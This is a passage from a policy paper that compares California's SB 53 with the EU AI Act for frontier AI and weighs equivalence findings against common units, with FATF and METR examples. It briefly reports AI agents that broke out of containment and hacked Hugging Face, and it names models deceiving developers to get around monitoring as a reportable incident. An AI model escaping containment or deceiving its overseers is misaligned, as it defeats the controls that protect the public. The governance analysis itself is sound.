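The clauses in all three states cover only federal measures. A developer that reports an incident under EU rules can't use that report to meet California's reporting requirement, even if the EU's rules are stricter.

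A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would, as introduced, protect a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a substantially similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. Under another clause, a developer could qualify by complying with a substantially similar law in another state.

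The Illinois bill itself treats the EU requirements as good enough, so no agency would compare them with the Illinois rules or review them later. If the EU weakened its code, developers could keep their protection from liability until the legislature changed the law. A safer version would let an agency designate the EU requirements and give it a duty like California's to revoke the designation.

### Foreign testers under the EU's AI Act

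The EU's AI Act applies equivalence to foreign testing bodies rather than foreign rules. In the EU, national authorities approve organisations, called notified bodies, to check whether products meet EU requirements. Under Article 39 of the Act, a body in another country may do the same work if that country has an agreement with the EU. The body must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance".

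"Equivalent" here describes the testing body, not its home country's AI law. A laboratory in Tokyo would test AI systems against EU requirements, and Japan's AI law would not affect the result.

The European Commission's *Recital 127* justifies the clause by linking the recognition of foreign test results to the EU's commitments under World Trade Organization rules on technical barriers to trade, and it urges the Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements. Recitals help people interpret an EU law but don't create duties by themselves, so a foreign country can't use this one to demand an agreement. Neither the clause nor the recital names a country that already has one.

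According to the recital, an agreement must cover this kind of testing. The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States had no annex on AI, so American laboratories would need at least a new annex before they could use Article 39.

Even with an agreement, foreign bodies would have limited work, mostly in regulated products and some biometric systems. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) sets out who checks which high-risk systems. For uses such as education, employment and law enforcement, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body, which a foreign provider can do at home without an agreement. For biometric systems, the provider can generally choose self-assessment if it fully applies the relevant standards, and otherwise needs a notified body. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the procedures in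 the law on those products.

### No route for frontier models

Article 39 belongs to the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, including the most capable ones. It contains no clause for recognising foreign rules and gives notified bodies no role. CSIS notes that the Act doesn't require outside evaluations of these models, so the EU has no standard certificate it could agree to accept from abroad.

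A developer can still use work it did for another government. If it doesn't follow the EU's code of practice, it can try to show the Commission that it meets its EU duties by other adequate means. It could submit a safety framework written for California, along with its test results. The Commission would then judge only whether the developer had met those duties, not whether California's law and supervision are as good as the EU's.

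An equivalence finding between California and the EU would therefore need new legislation on both sides. California's legislature could add foreign laws to the measures the Office may designate with only a few words. The EU would need a new clause that gave the Commission power to assess foreign regimes for general-purpose models and specified which duties a positive finding would lift.

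## A trial assessment of California's frontier AI law against the EU's

This section assesses whether frontier developers that follow California's law could skip the matching EU duties, as if the European Commission had to decide. The assessment is an exercise, because the Commission has no power to make such a finding.

California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. *Article 55, EU AI Act* (2024) requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the models secure. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which falls under Article 56, details how developers can meet these duties.

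The Commission should assess California's law against the results that Article 55 requires, because developers don't have to sign the code. The code can serve as a detailed example of how to achieve those results. If the Commission insisted on every item in it, it would demand more from a Californian developer than from a European one that hadn't signed.

### The scope and the five outcomes

The assessment covers catastrophic risks from the most capable models. A positive finding would apply only to "large frontier developers", since SB 53 places most of its duties on them alone. It would cover three risks that both regimes address: cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The EU code also lists harmful manipulation, such as distorting the beliefs of large populations. California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves this out,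 so the EU duties on manipulation would stay in force.

The two regimes also cover different cyberattacks. In California, an attack can count as a catastrophic risk if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If criminals directed a model step by step and caused $2 billion in damage, the attack would probably fall outside California's definition. The EU code covers both autonomous and human-directed attacks.

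The assessment asks whether California achieves five outcomes:

1. Developers find dangerous capabilities before release.
2. Safeguards match those capabilities.
3. Outsiders can check the developer's work.
4. The regulator learns of serious incidents in time.
5. Someone can compel a developer to correct a problem.

### Thresholds, deadlines and fines

| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 operations, a model presumably poses systemic risk | More than 10^26 operations |
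| Developer's yearly revenue | No threshold | More than $500 million for most duties |
| Size of the harm | No fixed figure | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
| Incident report: disrupted critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if the incident qualifies |
| Incident report: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 15 days, if the incident qualifies |
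| Incident report: a death | 10 days | 15 days, if the incident qualifies |
| Incident report: other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days, if the incident qualifies |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The EU deadlines come from the code, because Article 55 sets no number of days. An assessor has to be careful not to confuse them with the 15-day deadline for high-risk AI systems, such as some medical software, which doesn't apply to general-purpose models. The law firm Freshfields used that deadline when it compared the two regimes soon after Newsom signed SB 53, and found similar timing, with 15 days on each side.

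The tenfold gap between the compute thresholds matters less for this exercise than its size suggests, because the finding would not cover a model that falls under the EU rules but not under SB 53, such as one trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the state's definitions. After each change, the Commission would have to check which developers were still covered.

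### Finding dangerous capabilities before release

Under the EU code, a developer must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. Its testers must try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out dangerous abilities. Where appropriate, they should have access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests that most tests need at least 20 business days.

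SB 53 is much less specific. A large developer must publish and follow a framework, which is a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

But the law sets no minimum quality for the tests. A developer could ask its model 50 multiple-choice questions about viruses, describe this method honestly in its framework and arguably comply.

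**This requirement is judged to be met with a condition.** The Commission could require each developer to promise, in its California framework, to test its models before release and without safeguards, using methods as good as those the EU expects. The tests would also have to cover cyberattacks directed by people. California could then enforce the promise, because SB 53 makes developers follow their own frameworks.

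The condition would need to end a developer's EU relief as soon as it weakened the promise. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it. A developer could therefore loosen its testing rules on 1 June, release a model on 2 June and publish the new rules on 1 July.

### Matching safeguards to the danger

In the earlier case, a developer finds shortly before release that its model helps with making a pathogen. Under the EU code, the developer can't release the model until it has judged the remaining risk acceptable. It has to add safeguards, reassess the model and justify the release in detail to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

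SB 53 prohibits a developer from releasing a model with a worrying risk assessment only if the developer promised in its framework to hold such a model back. Otherwise, the developer can release the model and publish a summary of the result, perhaps with details removed for public safety.

In a paper from late 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that a company can identify a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use and still have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. That is true of the statute itself, although a company would have such a duty if it promised in its framework to reduce the risk.

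The EU doesn't set a fixed safety level either. Developers that follow the code choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, and a careless developer could choose bad ones. But they must define measurable levels of danger, leave a safety margin and, unlike in California, justify their choices to a regulator that can reject them.

**We judge that this requirement is not met**, though a more generous assessor might accept a solution in which the Commission again asks developers to put a promise in their frameworks. Developers are already expected to test their models under SB 53, so a condition about testing would only improve the tests. But they aren't expected to hold back a dangerous model, so a condition about safeguards would have to create that entire duty. California would contribute only a fine of up to $1 million for breaking it.

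### Letting outsiders check

California's law favours disclosure to the public, while the EU's favours disclosure to the regulator. In California, large developers must publish their whole framework, apart from redactions that they must explain and justify. In the EU, developers that follow the code publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate risks. They give the AI Office the full framework and a report on each model, with no redactions unless national security law requires them.

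The EU code also calls for independent evaluators to test a model before release. Developers can go without them if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. SB 53 requires developers to publish how far they involved outside evaluators, but does not require them to involve any.

More recent California laws don't close this gap. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes one law that creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors and another that sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor.

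Outside checks matter most when a developer hides a bad result. Under the EU code, developers must give the AI Office at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If 2 percent of the outputs contained dangerous help, five samples would include at least one such output only about 10 percent of the time (1 − 0.98^5). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 100 would raise the chance to about 87 percent. It can also test the model itself. In California, the hidden result would have to be exposed by a whistleblower, a journalist or an evaluator the developer had voluntarily given access.

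SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An engineer on another team who saw a hidden test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

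**We judge that California's law meets this requirement, with a condition.** Each developer would have to use qualified outside evaluators before release, with the same exceptions as under the EU code, and send the AI Office its unredacted framework and test results. The AI Office would also keep its power to test the model.

### Hearing about incidents in time

California's 15-day deadline is slow for a cyberattack, but the Commission could fix that by requiring faster copies of the reports. The bigger problem is that developers don't have to report many serious incidents at all. SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

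- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

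A recent case shows what this list can miss. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. If nobody is hurt and the damage stays below $1 billion, only the clause on deception can apply, and that clause has its own conditions.

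The EU code requires a developer to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and it lists cyberattacks as an example. The duty applies throughout a model's life, even if the model hasn't been released. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack if the breach counted as serious.

Even when a developer reports an incident to California, the EU may not hear about it. SB 53 allows the state to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign regulators. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law.

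**California's law does not meet the EU standard for incident reporting.** A condition requiring developers to report everything the EU counts as serious, by the EU's deadlines, would only repeat the EU rule. The Commission should leave incident reporting out of the equivalence finding and keep the EU's own reporting duty in force. This would add little work for developers, because the two reports on a serious incident would contain much of the same information.

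### Forcing a developer to correct a problem

According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can first demand documents, then evaluate the model if the documents aren't enough, and finally require the developer to improve its safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can also fine a developer that refuses to take these measures, blocks access to a model or supplies misleading information.

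SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop a release or recall a model. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for breaking its framework, failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident or making a false statement about its risks. General state laws might allow the Attorney General to seek more, but the Commission couldn't assume that a court would agree.

The maximum fines also differ widely. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum is $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation under SB 53. Suppose that fixing a fault would delay a release by a month and cost this developer $50 million. A $1 million fine wouldn't persuade it to fix the fault, but even a tenth of the EU maximum, $60 million, probably would. The Attorney General might be able to count several violations, but SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them, and it would take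 50 violations at the maximum fine to match the cost of the delay.

**Judgement: not met.** No condition can repair this, because a developer can't give California's Attorney General new powers.

### The overall verdict

| Outcome | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities found before release | Met with a condition | California requires published assessments but sets no standard for them |
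| Safeguards match capabilities | Not met | Developers have no duty to act on a bad result unless they promised to |
| Outsiders can check | Met with a condition | The public sees a lot, but nobody has a right to test the model |
| Regulator learns of incidents | Not met | The definition leaves out serious incidents |
| Someone can compel correction | Not met | The state can impose small fines but can't stop a release |

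These judgements lead to different verdicts depending on the legal test and on whether the Commission compares individual rules or the whole regime:

| | Rule by rule | Whole regime |
|---|---|---|
| "Comparable" | Yes for testing and outside checks, with conditions | Probably no |
| "Essentially equivalent" | No | No |

The Commission could find the two laws comparable rule by rule, recognising California's rules on testing and outside checks while keeping the EU's other duties. Developers could then use their California framework and test reports, with the additions above, in place of some EU paperwork. This wouldn't save them much work, since they would still have to justify each release to the AI Office.

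**If the test is whether the whole regime is comparable**, the Commission has to give a single answer. The better answer is no, because no Californian rule has the same effect as a power to stop a release. A lenient assessor could argue that public frameworks and protected whistleblowers put enough pressure on developers to make up for the missing powers. The CFTC reasoned in a similar way about the missing European rule on swap margin. But publicity may or may not persuade a developer to wait.

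Comparing whole regimes usually helps a regime with uneven rules, but here California would lose the partial recognition it could get for its better rules.

The "essentially equivalent" test can accommodate voluntary promises, as the EU's finding on American data protection shows, but it requires effective supervision of the companies that make them. SB 53 gives no Californian authority the right to inspect a developer's tests, so the two outcomes that would pass the looser test fail this one. In a comparison of the whole regimes, SB 53's lack of any power to stop a dangerous release resembles the lack of legal remedies in *Schrems*, a gap that strengths elsewhere couldn't offset.

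In September, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the governor was reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier. If the legislature adopted the state's November recommendations on independent testing, incident reporting and emergency shutdown, the judgements on the last three outcomes could all change in California's favour. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would apply from 2028.

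### Is SB 53 too weak for a national standard?

ARI calls SB 53 a good first step but argues that it would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal law because it has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments, no standards for those commitments, no way for an agency to update the rules, and no emergency powers.

ARI's point about updates applies specifically to Congress, which can take years to amend a law. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could correct SB 53 much sooner. The other three objections match weaknesses in the trial assessment and would matter to any regulator that relied on SB 53 instead of its own rules.

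To show how weak the standards are, ARI imagines a company that announces it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The example is a little unfair, because the Attorney General could argue that such a statement isn't a proper framework, which must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including safeguards. But a slightly longer document with equally weak promises would be much harder to challenge.

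SB 53's defenders see it as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law trusts companies to design their own safety practices and gives government bodies a role in verifying their claims. This approach is reasonable when nobody knows which practices work best, but verification is the weaker part of the law, and the report concludes that California needs stronger evaluation and better information about serious incidents. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI, one of the regulated companies, also wanted amendments to expand the law's safeguards.

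ARI later published its own plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which distinguishes between checking whether a developer follows its framework and checking whether the framework is good enough. California's Attorney General can punish a developer that fails the first check, but SB 53 assigns nobody to do the second. The EU's AI Office can do both. ARI would give both jobs to federal examiners and let senior officials halt a dangerous model for 72 hours, after which the government would have to ask a court for more time.

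A federal law along these lines would do much better than SB 53 in the same trial assessment because it would fill the gaps in safeguards and correction. SB 53 can therefore be a sensible state law and still a poor basis for recognition abroad.

### Would the EU satisfy California?

California's equivalence clause covers only federal measures, but the same five outcomes can be used to assess the EU from California's side. The EU would pass on testing, safeguards and correction, because its rules are stricter on all three. Freshfields also expects companies that comply with the EU's rules for general-purpose models to be well placed to meet California's.

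The EU doesn't always require developers to publish their frameworks, so a finding of equivalence on outside checks would need a condition. A developer could meet that condition by posting its framework on its website.

Incident reporting would need more work. California has a 24-hour reporting rule for imminent danger, which the EU code lacks. California also requires a report when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody is harmed. Under the EU code, this might count only as a near miss. The developer might then have to update its report on the model, but would face no incident-reporting deadline.

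California also asks large developers for a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In the EU, a developer must complete its full assessment and report before it puts a model on the market, but a model used only internally may never reach that stage. Covering these models is a strength of SB 53, because ARI's later plan cites evidence that they can reach dangerous levels of capability before the public gets access to them.

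California could therefore recognise the EU regime on condition that developers publish their frameworks, submit their internal-use summaries and report the kinds of incident that the EU rules leave out. It would also have to limit the finding to developers that follow the EU code, or check how the others meet Article 55. The two results differ because developers can fill most of the gaps in the EU regime themselves, but only California's legislature can give the state the power to stop a release.

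### What only practice can show

Several of these judgements could change once the Commission looked beyond the texts:

- **Testing.** The AI Office could take a model released in both places and compare the summary published in California with the full report in its own files. If the summary left out a worrying result, California's transparency would be worth less than it seems.
- **Safeguards.** The Commission could ask whether any developer had delayed a release because of its framework, and whether any had loosened its framework shortly before a release. If several had accepted costly delays, the judgement on safeguards would look too harsh.
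- **Incidents.** California's yearly summaries will contain only anonymous totals, so the Commission would need to ask developers how many incidents they had judged too small to report.
- **Enforcement.** A court case would show how California counts violations and how closely its Attorney General reads the frameworks.
- **Exemptions.** SB 53 gives way when it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. The Commission would have to find out whether any developer relies on this, and for which models.

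The EU's record needs the same scrutiny. The AI Office could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice. Informal talks may work well, especially when both sides know a fine could follow. But if the AI Office never required a change that a developer resisted, the EU's lead on correction would be mostly in the text of its law rather than in practice.

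Good results in California would also be hard to interpret, because most developers of the most capable models have signed the EU code. If they test their models carefully, they may do so because of EU rules rather than SB 53. The Commission could then release them from EU duties based on results that those duties had produced. Before relying on such results, it should check whether the same developers were less thorough in testing models that they used only in California.

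## Whether equivalence findings could replace common units

The trial assessment gave a detailed picture of one state's law, but the members of an international agreement need more than that. They want to judge whether a given state does enough, rank states, add up everyone's efforts and track change from year to year. They also want to expose free riders, meaning states that benefit from other countries' safety work and do little themselves. Climate negotiators can use tonnes of greenhouse gas for all five jobs. In AI, units and findings are good at different ones:

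| Job | Common unit, such as money spent or models tested | Equivalence findings |
|---|---|---|
| Judge one state's effort | Quick, but misses quality | Slow, but can weigh quality |
| Rank states | Easy, though the order may mean little | Only a yes or no, from assessors with different standards |
| Add efforts up | Easy | Impossible |
| Track change | Yearly figures | Only when an assessor reviews a finding |
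| Expose free riders | Shows who does little, but not who does it badly | Can show that good-looking rules are weak, but only in states that someone assesses |

Equivalence findings are clearly better than common units for comparing laws. California and the EU both require safety frameworks and incident reports, so a count of duties would make their laws look similar, but the trial assessment found that only the EU can stop a release.

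For most of the other jobs, the problem is that an equivalence finding compares a state with one assessor, whose own rules can change. In July 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. A country with such duties already in force could have become stricter than the EU without changing its own law. Australia's credit-rating law, by contrast, stopped meeting the EU's standard because EU law had become stricter.

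Common units aren't perfectly stable either, since governments argue about base years and thresholds. But once they agree on a new definition, they can usually recalculate the old figures. An authority would have to repeat much of the assessment to redo a 2024 equivalence finding by 2026 standards.

### The number of findings

If every jurisdiction judges every other, *n* jurisdictions need *n* × (*n* − 1) findings. A central assessor needs only one for each:

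| Jurisdictions | Each judges all the others | One central assessor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 30 | 870 | 30 |

These numbers are ambitious compared with the EU's record on personal data. The European Commission adopted its first adequacy decisions in July 2000, and Rijo lists 17 countries, territories and organisations that had one in September 2026. Adding two annulled decisions on the US and a second decision on the UK, covering law enforcement data, brings the total to about 20 in 26 years, or one every 16 months. At that pace, an authority would need about 12 years to assess nine other jurisdictions and 38 years to assess 29.

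An AI authority could probably work faster than the Commission, whose pace also reflects which countries asked and how much it wanted to say yes. Brazil's decision took less than five months once the draft was ready. But an AI authority would also have to review its old findings sooner than the Commission did. The EU's current data protection law has applied since May 2018, and the Commission didn't report until January 2024 that all eleven findings it had inherited from the previous law still held.

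The figure of 870 also overstates the work for frontier models, because few countries host a developer. If only 3 of the 30 do, each of those 3 needs a finding from each of the other 29 countries, for a total of 3 × 29 = 87 findings. Each host would still have to answer 29 sets of questions, which would leave the staff of its testing institute less time to test models.

A central assessor saves all this work, but its mistakes affect every authority that relies on it. Suppose an assessor wrongly approves an unsafe regime one time in ten. If 29 authorities judge the regime independently, about three will approve it, and those three should look again when they see that the other 26 refused. If a central assessor makes the same mistake, all 29 authorities will rely on the wrong approval. In practice, the 29 authorities would read many of the same documents, so they would tend to make the same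 mistakes.

### Why findings do not chain

If country A accepts B and B accepts C, A may still reject C. One reason is that small gaps add up. Suppose each authority tolerates a shortfall of up to five percentage points in the share of dangerous faults that developers correct. If developers correct 40 percent under A's regime, 36 percent under B's and 32 percent under C's, then A accepts B and B accepts C, because both gaps are four points. But C is eight points behind A, so A rejects it.

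The authorities may also care about different things. B might recognise C's institute only for its tests of hacking, which are good. A relies on B for tests of both hacking and pathogens, but C doesn't test for pathogens, so A can reasonably reject C even though nobody has made a mistake.

Equivalence findings require a separate decision for each pair of jurisdictions, in each direction. In the trial assessment, California could recognise the EU's regime subject to conditions, but the EU couldn't recognise California's regime as a whole. With a common unit, there is no need to check every pair: if A spends more than B and B spends more than C, then A spends more than C.

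Chains of findings can also let C's models reach A indirectly. If B admits C's models without another test, a company in B can build a product on one of them and sell it in A. A should therefore limit its finding on B to models that B's own institute has tested.

### States with no rules to assess

An assessor that requires binding rules, as the Commission does in finance, can't declare a state equivalent if it has only voluntary guidelines. That result doesn't show that the state's developers are careless. A list of positive findings omits states that failed, states that never asked to be assessed and states with no rules, without distinguishing among them. A common unit gives each of them a number, even if the number is zero. The parties to an agreement based on findings should therefore publish the reason each missing state is not on the list.

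Military AI would be a larger gap. Schwab and colleagues left defence and national security out of their study because governments often don't publish their rules in these areas, and a researcher can't tell an unpublished rule from one that doesn't exist. An equivalence assessor would have the same problem. A common unit probably wouldn't help much, since a government that hides its military rules is likely to hide its military training runs too.

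### Can an assessor observe safety at all?

An equivalence finding is supposed to compare results, and the most important result in frontier AI is the absence of a catastrophe. The hardest objection to using these findings for AI is that catastrophes are rare, so a record without one is weak evidence that a regime works. Suppose a good regime has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year and a bad one has a 5 percent chance. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90 percent under the good regime (0.99^10) and 60 percent under the bad one (0.95^10). After such a decade, an assessor who began with even odds would be only about 60 percent confident that the regime was the good one.

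Tests provide faster evidence, but they become outdated quickly. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR (2026) reported in June that the model had solved some tasks that no public model it had tested before had solved, and that it couldn't set a limit without more hard tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. If B's institute kept using last year's tests, its pass rate might look fine even as the tests became less informative.

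Developers also hold most of the evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on evidence from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR got much deeper access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a developer whose models help build their successors may reach dangerous capabilities before regulators are ready. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August to October 2026, METR received internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

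Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main analysis, which used a composite of many benchmarks, gave a ratio of 1.9. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

Readers can't check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose which conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but it acknowledged that readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

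Anthropic's reason is a fair one for withholding details from competitors, but not from a regulator, who could read the evidence in confidence.

Anthropic's own public account was less informative than METR's. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling. In the private version, Brinsa reports, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

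The small gap between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. A foreign authority that read only the public report would probably have concluded that it hadn't.

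Most equivalence assessors would be in a weaker position than METR, which had Anthropic's consent. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the company and read the full report (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Country A can't subpoena a developer in country B, so it will see at most what B's institute can obtain and share. If B's law gives the institute no right to internal evidence, A will judge B's regime largely on what companies publish.

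### Judging intermediate results

The best reply to the objection is that an assessor can check the steps that should prevent a catastrophe instead of waiting for one. It can check whether B's testers find planted faults, whether developers then fix them, and how soon the regulator learns of incidents.

An assessor can also check whether a developer's argument follows from its evidence, even without knowing how large the risk is. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had written in February about the risks of automated research and found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the company had cited a staff survey with weaknesses in its sample size, questions and framing.

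Similarly, large clearing houses rarely fail, so financial regulators compare them by how much margin they collect. But regulators have decades of market prices, which show how often a given amount of margin would have covered the losses. Nobody has comparable data on how much a month of testing lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe.

Intermediate results can therefore show that a regime lacks something important, such as any power to stop a release, but they are much less reliable for showing that two functioning regimes are equally safe. A can be fairly confident when it refuses a regime with an obvious gap, but it should treat its approvals as provisional and keep retesting them.

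The same objection applies to units. Spending and training compute are easier to observe than safety, but only because they measure something else.

### Grades for laws and grades for results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, already assesses countries centrally. It and its nine regional partner bodies cover 205 jurisdictions, according to i-AML's *FATF*, a summary of the ratings. If each jurisdiction had to judge every other, they would need 41,820 findings.

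Under FATF's *5th Round Revised Methodology*, assessors judge technical compliance and effectiveness separately. For technical compliance, they check whether a country has the laws and institutions that FATF's 40 recommendations require. For effectiveness, they grade how well the country achieves each of 11 outcomes in practice, using the grades high, substantial, moderate and low. According to Isle of Man GSC's *Financial Action Task Force Immediate Outcomes explained*, a "substantial" result needs moderate improvements and a "moderate" one needs major improvements.

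The effectiveness grades have been poor. Before the current round of assessments began in 2024, 97 percent of 120 countries had low or moderate grades for preventing money laundering and terrorist financing in the private sector, the trade publication FST reported. AML Intelligence's *Majority of countries deficient in countering terrorist financing* (2025) reports that 69 percent of countries have major or structural weaknesses in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people who finance terrorism. An assessor who read only the laws could have missed much of this. Money launderers hide their work, so FATF also has to judge outcomes it can't observe directly, but it has still given most countries bad grades.

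Grades are more useful to an international agreement than a yes-or-no finding, because members can compare countries on one outcome and see whether a country has improved since its last assessment. FATF publishes the results in a single table, and the 2026 update that AMLP Forum describes coincided with the addition of Kuwait and Papua New Guinea to the "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring. The table and grey list identify the countries that lag behind, which a list of positive findings can't do.

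Grades can't be added, because two "moderate" results don't make a "substantial" one. The table also goes back to 2014, so two countries' grades may come from assessments many years apart. An AI version would need much more frequent updates.

FATF has 40 agreed recommendations, and AI has nothing similar. Governments might find it easier to agree on outcomes than on rules. They could start with the five outcomes in the trial assessment and grade each one on FATF's scale. Each authority could then choose its own passing grade. Country A might accept "substantial" for testing before release, while a more cautious country might insist on "high". A central team would carry out 30 investigations instead of 870, and each country would still make its own decision.

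### Certifying whole jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a central assessor, a new International AI Organization, whose verdicts would have direct consequences. The organisation would certify jurisdictions, rather than firms, against minimum standards. National regulators would still deal with the developers, which should reassure governments worried that foreign inspectors might take their companies' secrets. A state without enough expertise could ask the organisation to monitor firms on its behalf.

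Participating states would enforce the standards by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions. Because the ban covers the whole supply chain, it would also block such goods from entering through B.

After some lead time, a state might also need to have these bans in its own law to keep its certificate. Under this plan, states would have to act together to avoid punishing a violator, whereas they normally have to act together to punish one, and each is tempted to leave the job to others.

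The plan has two main weaknesses. First, it needs agreed minimum standards, and Trager and colleagues make it conditional on enough international consensus. Second, it is hard to believe that governments would ban a dominant supplier. Europeans use American chatbots almost exclusively, so if the United States failed certification, European governments would have to block the chatbots or ignore their own rule. They would probably press the central assessor to certify the United States instead. That assessor would then be as exposed to politics as the European Commission.

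Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to set milestones, followed by no more than six months of talks on the organisation's structure. More than three years later, there is no sign that governments have begun to build the organisation. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review of treaty proposals, cites the plan but recommends a conditional treaty.

Trager later co-wrote a paper that suggests something closer to equivalence. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) summarise a meeting of experts on a law Britain was then preparing. They recommend that Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible, but keep the power to prevent harm directly in emergencies. They want evaluators and regulators in many countries to give one another such assurances, but concede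 that no state can create this system alone. Britain could still have started with one or two regulators it trusted, which is an advantage over a plan that needs a new organisation first.

### Using units as evidence for a finding

An agreement can use both common units and equivalence findings. Howell and Ifayemi recommend that governments agree early on capability thresholds, which would determine which models need extra rules, so that the rules themselves are easier to align. Agreeing on thresholds first would also suit equivalence assessments. A shared threshold would ensure that every state reported on the same kind of model, though it wouldn't measure any state's effort.

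States could then publish a few figures about those models, and a central team could use the figures as evidence for its grades. The following numbers are invented:

| | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released this year | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Models that outsiders tested before release | 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Tester-days per tested model | 200 | 10 | – | |
| Grade for testing | Substantial | Low | None, because D has no binding rules | |

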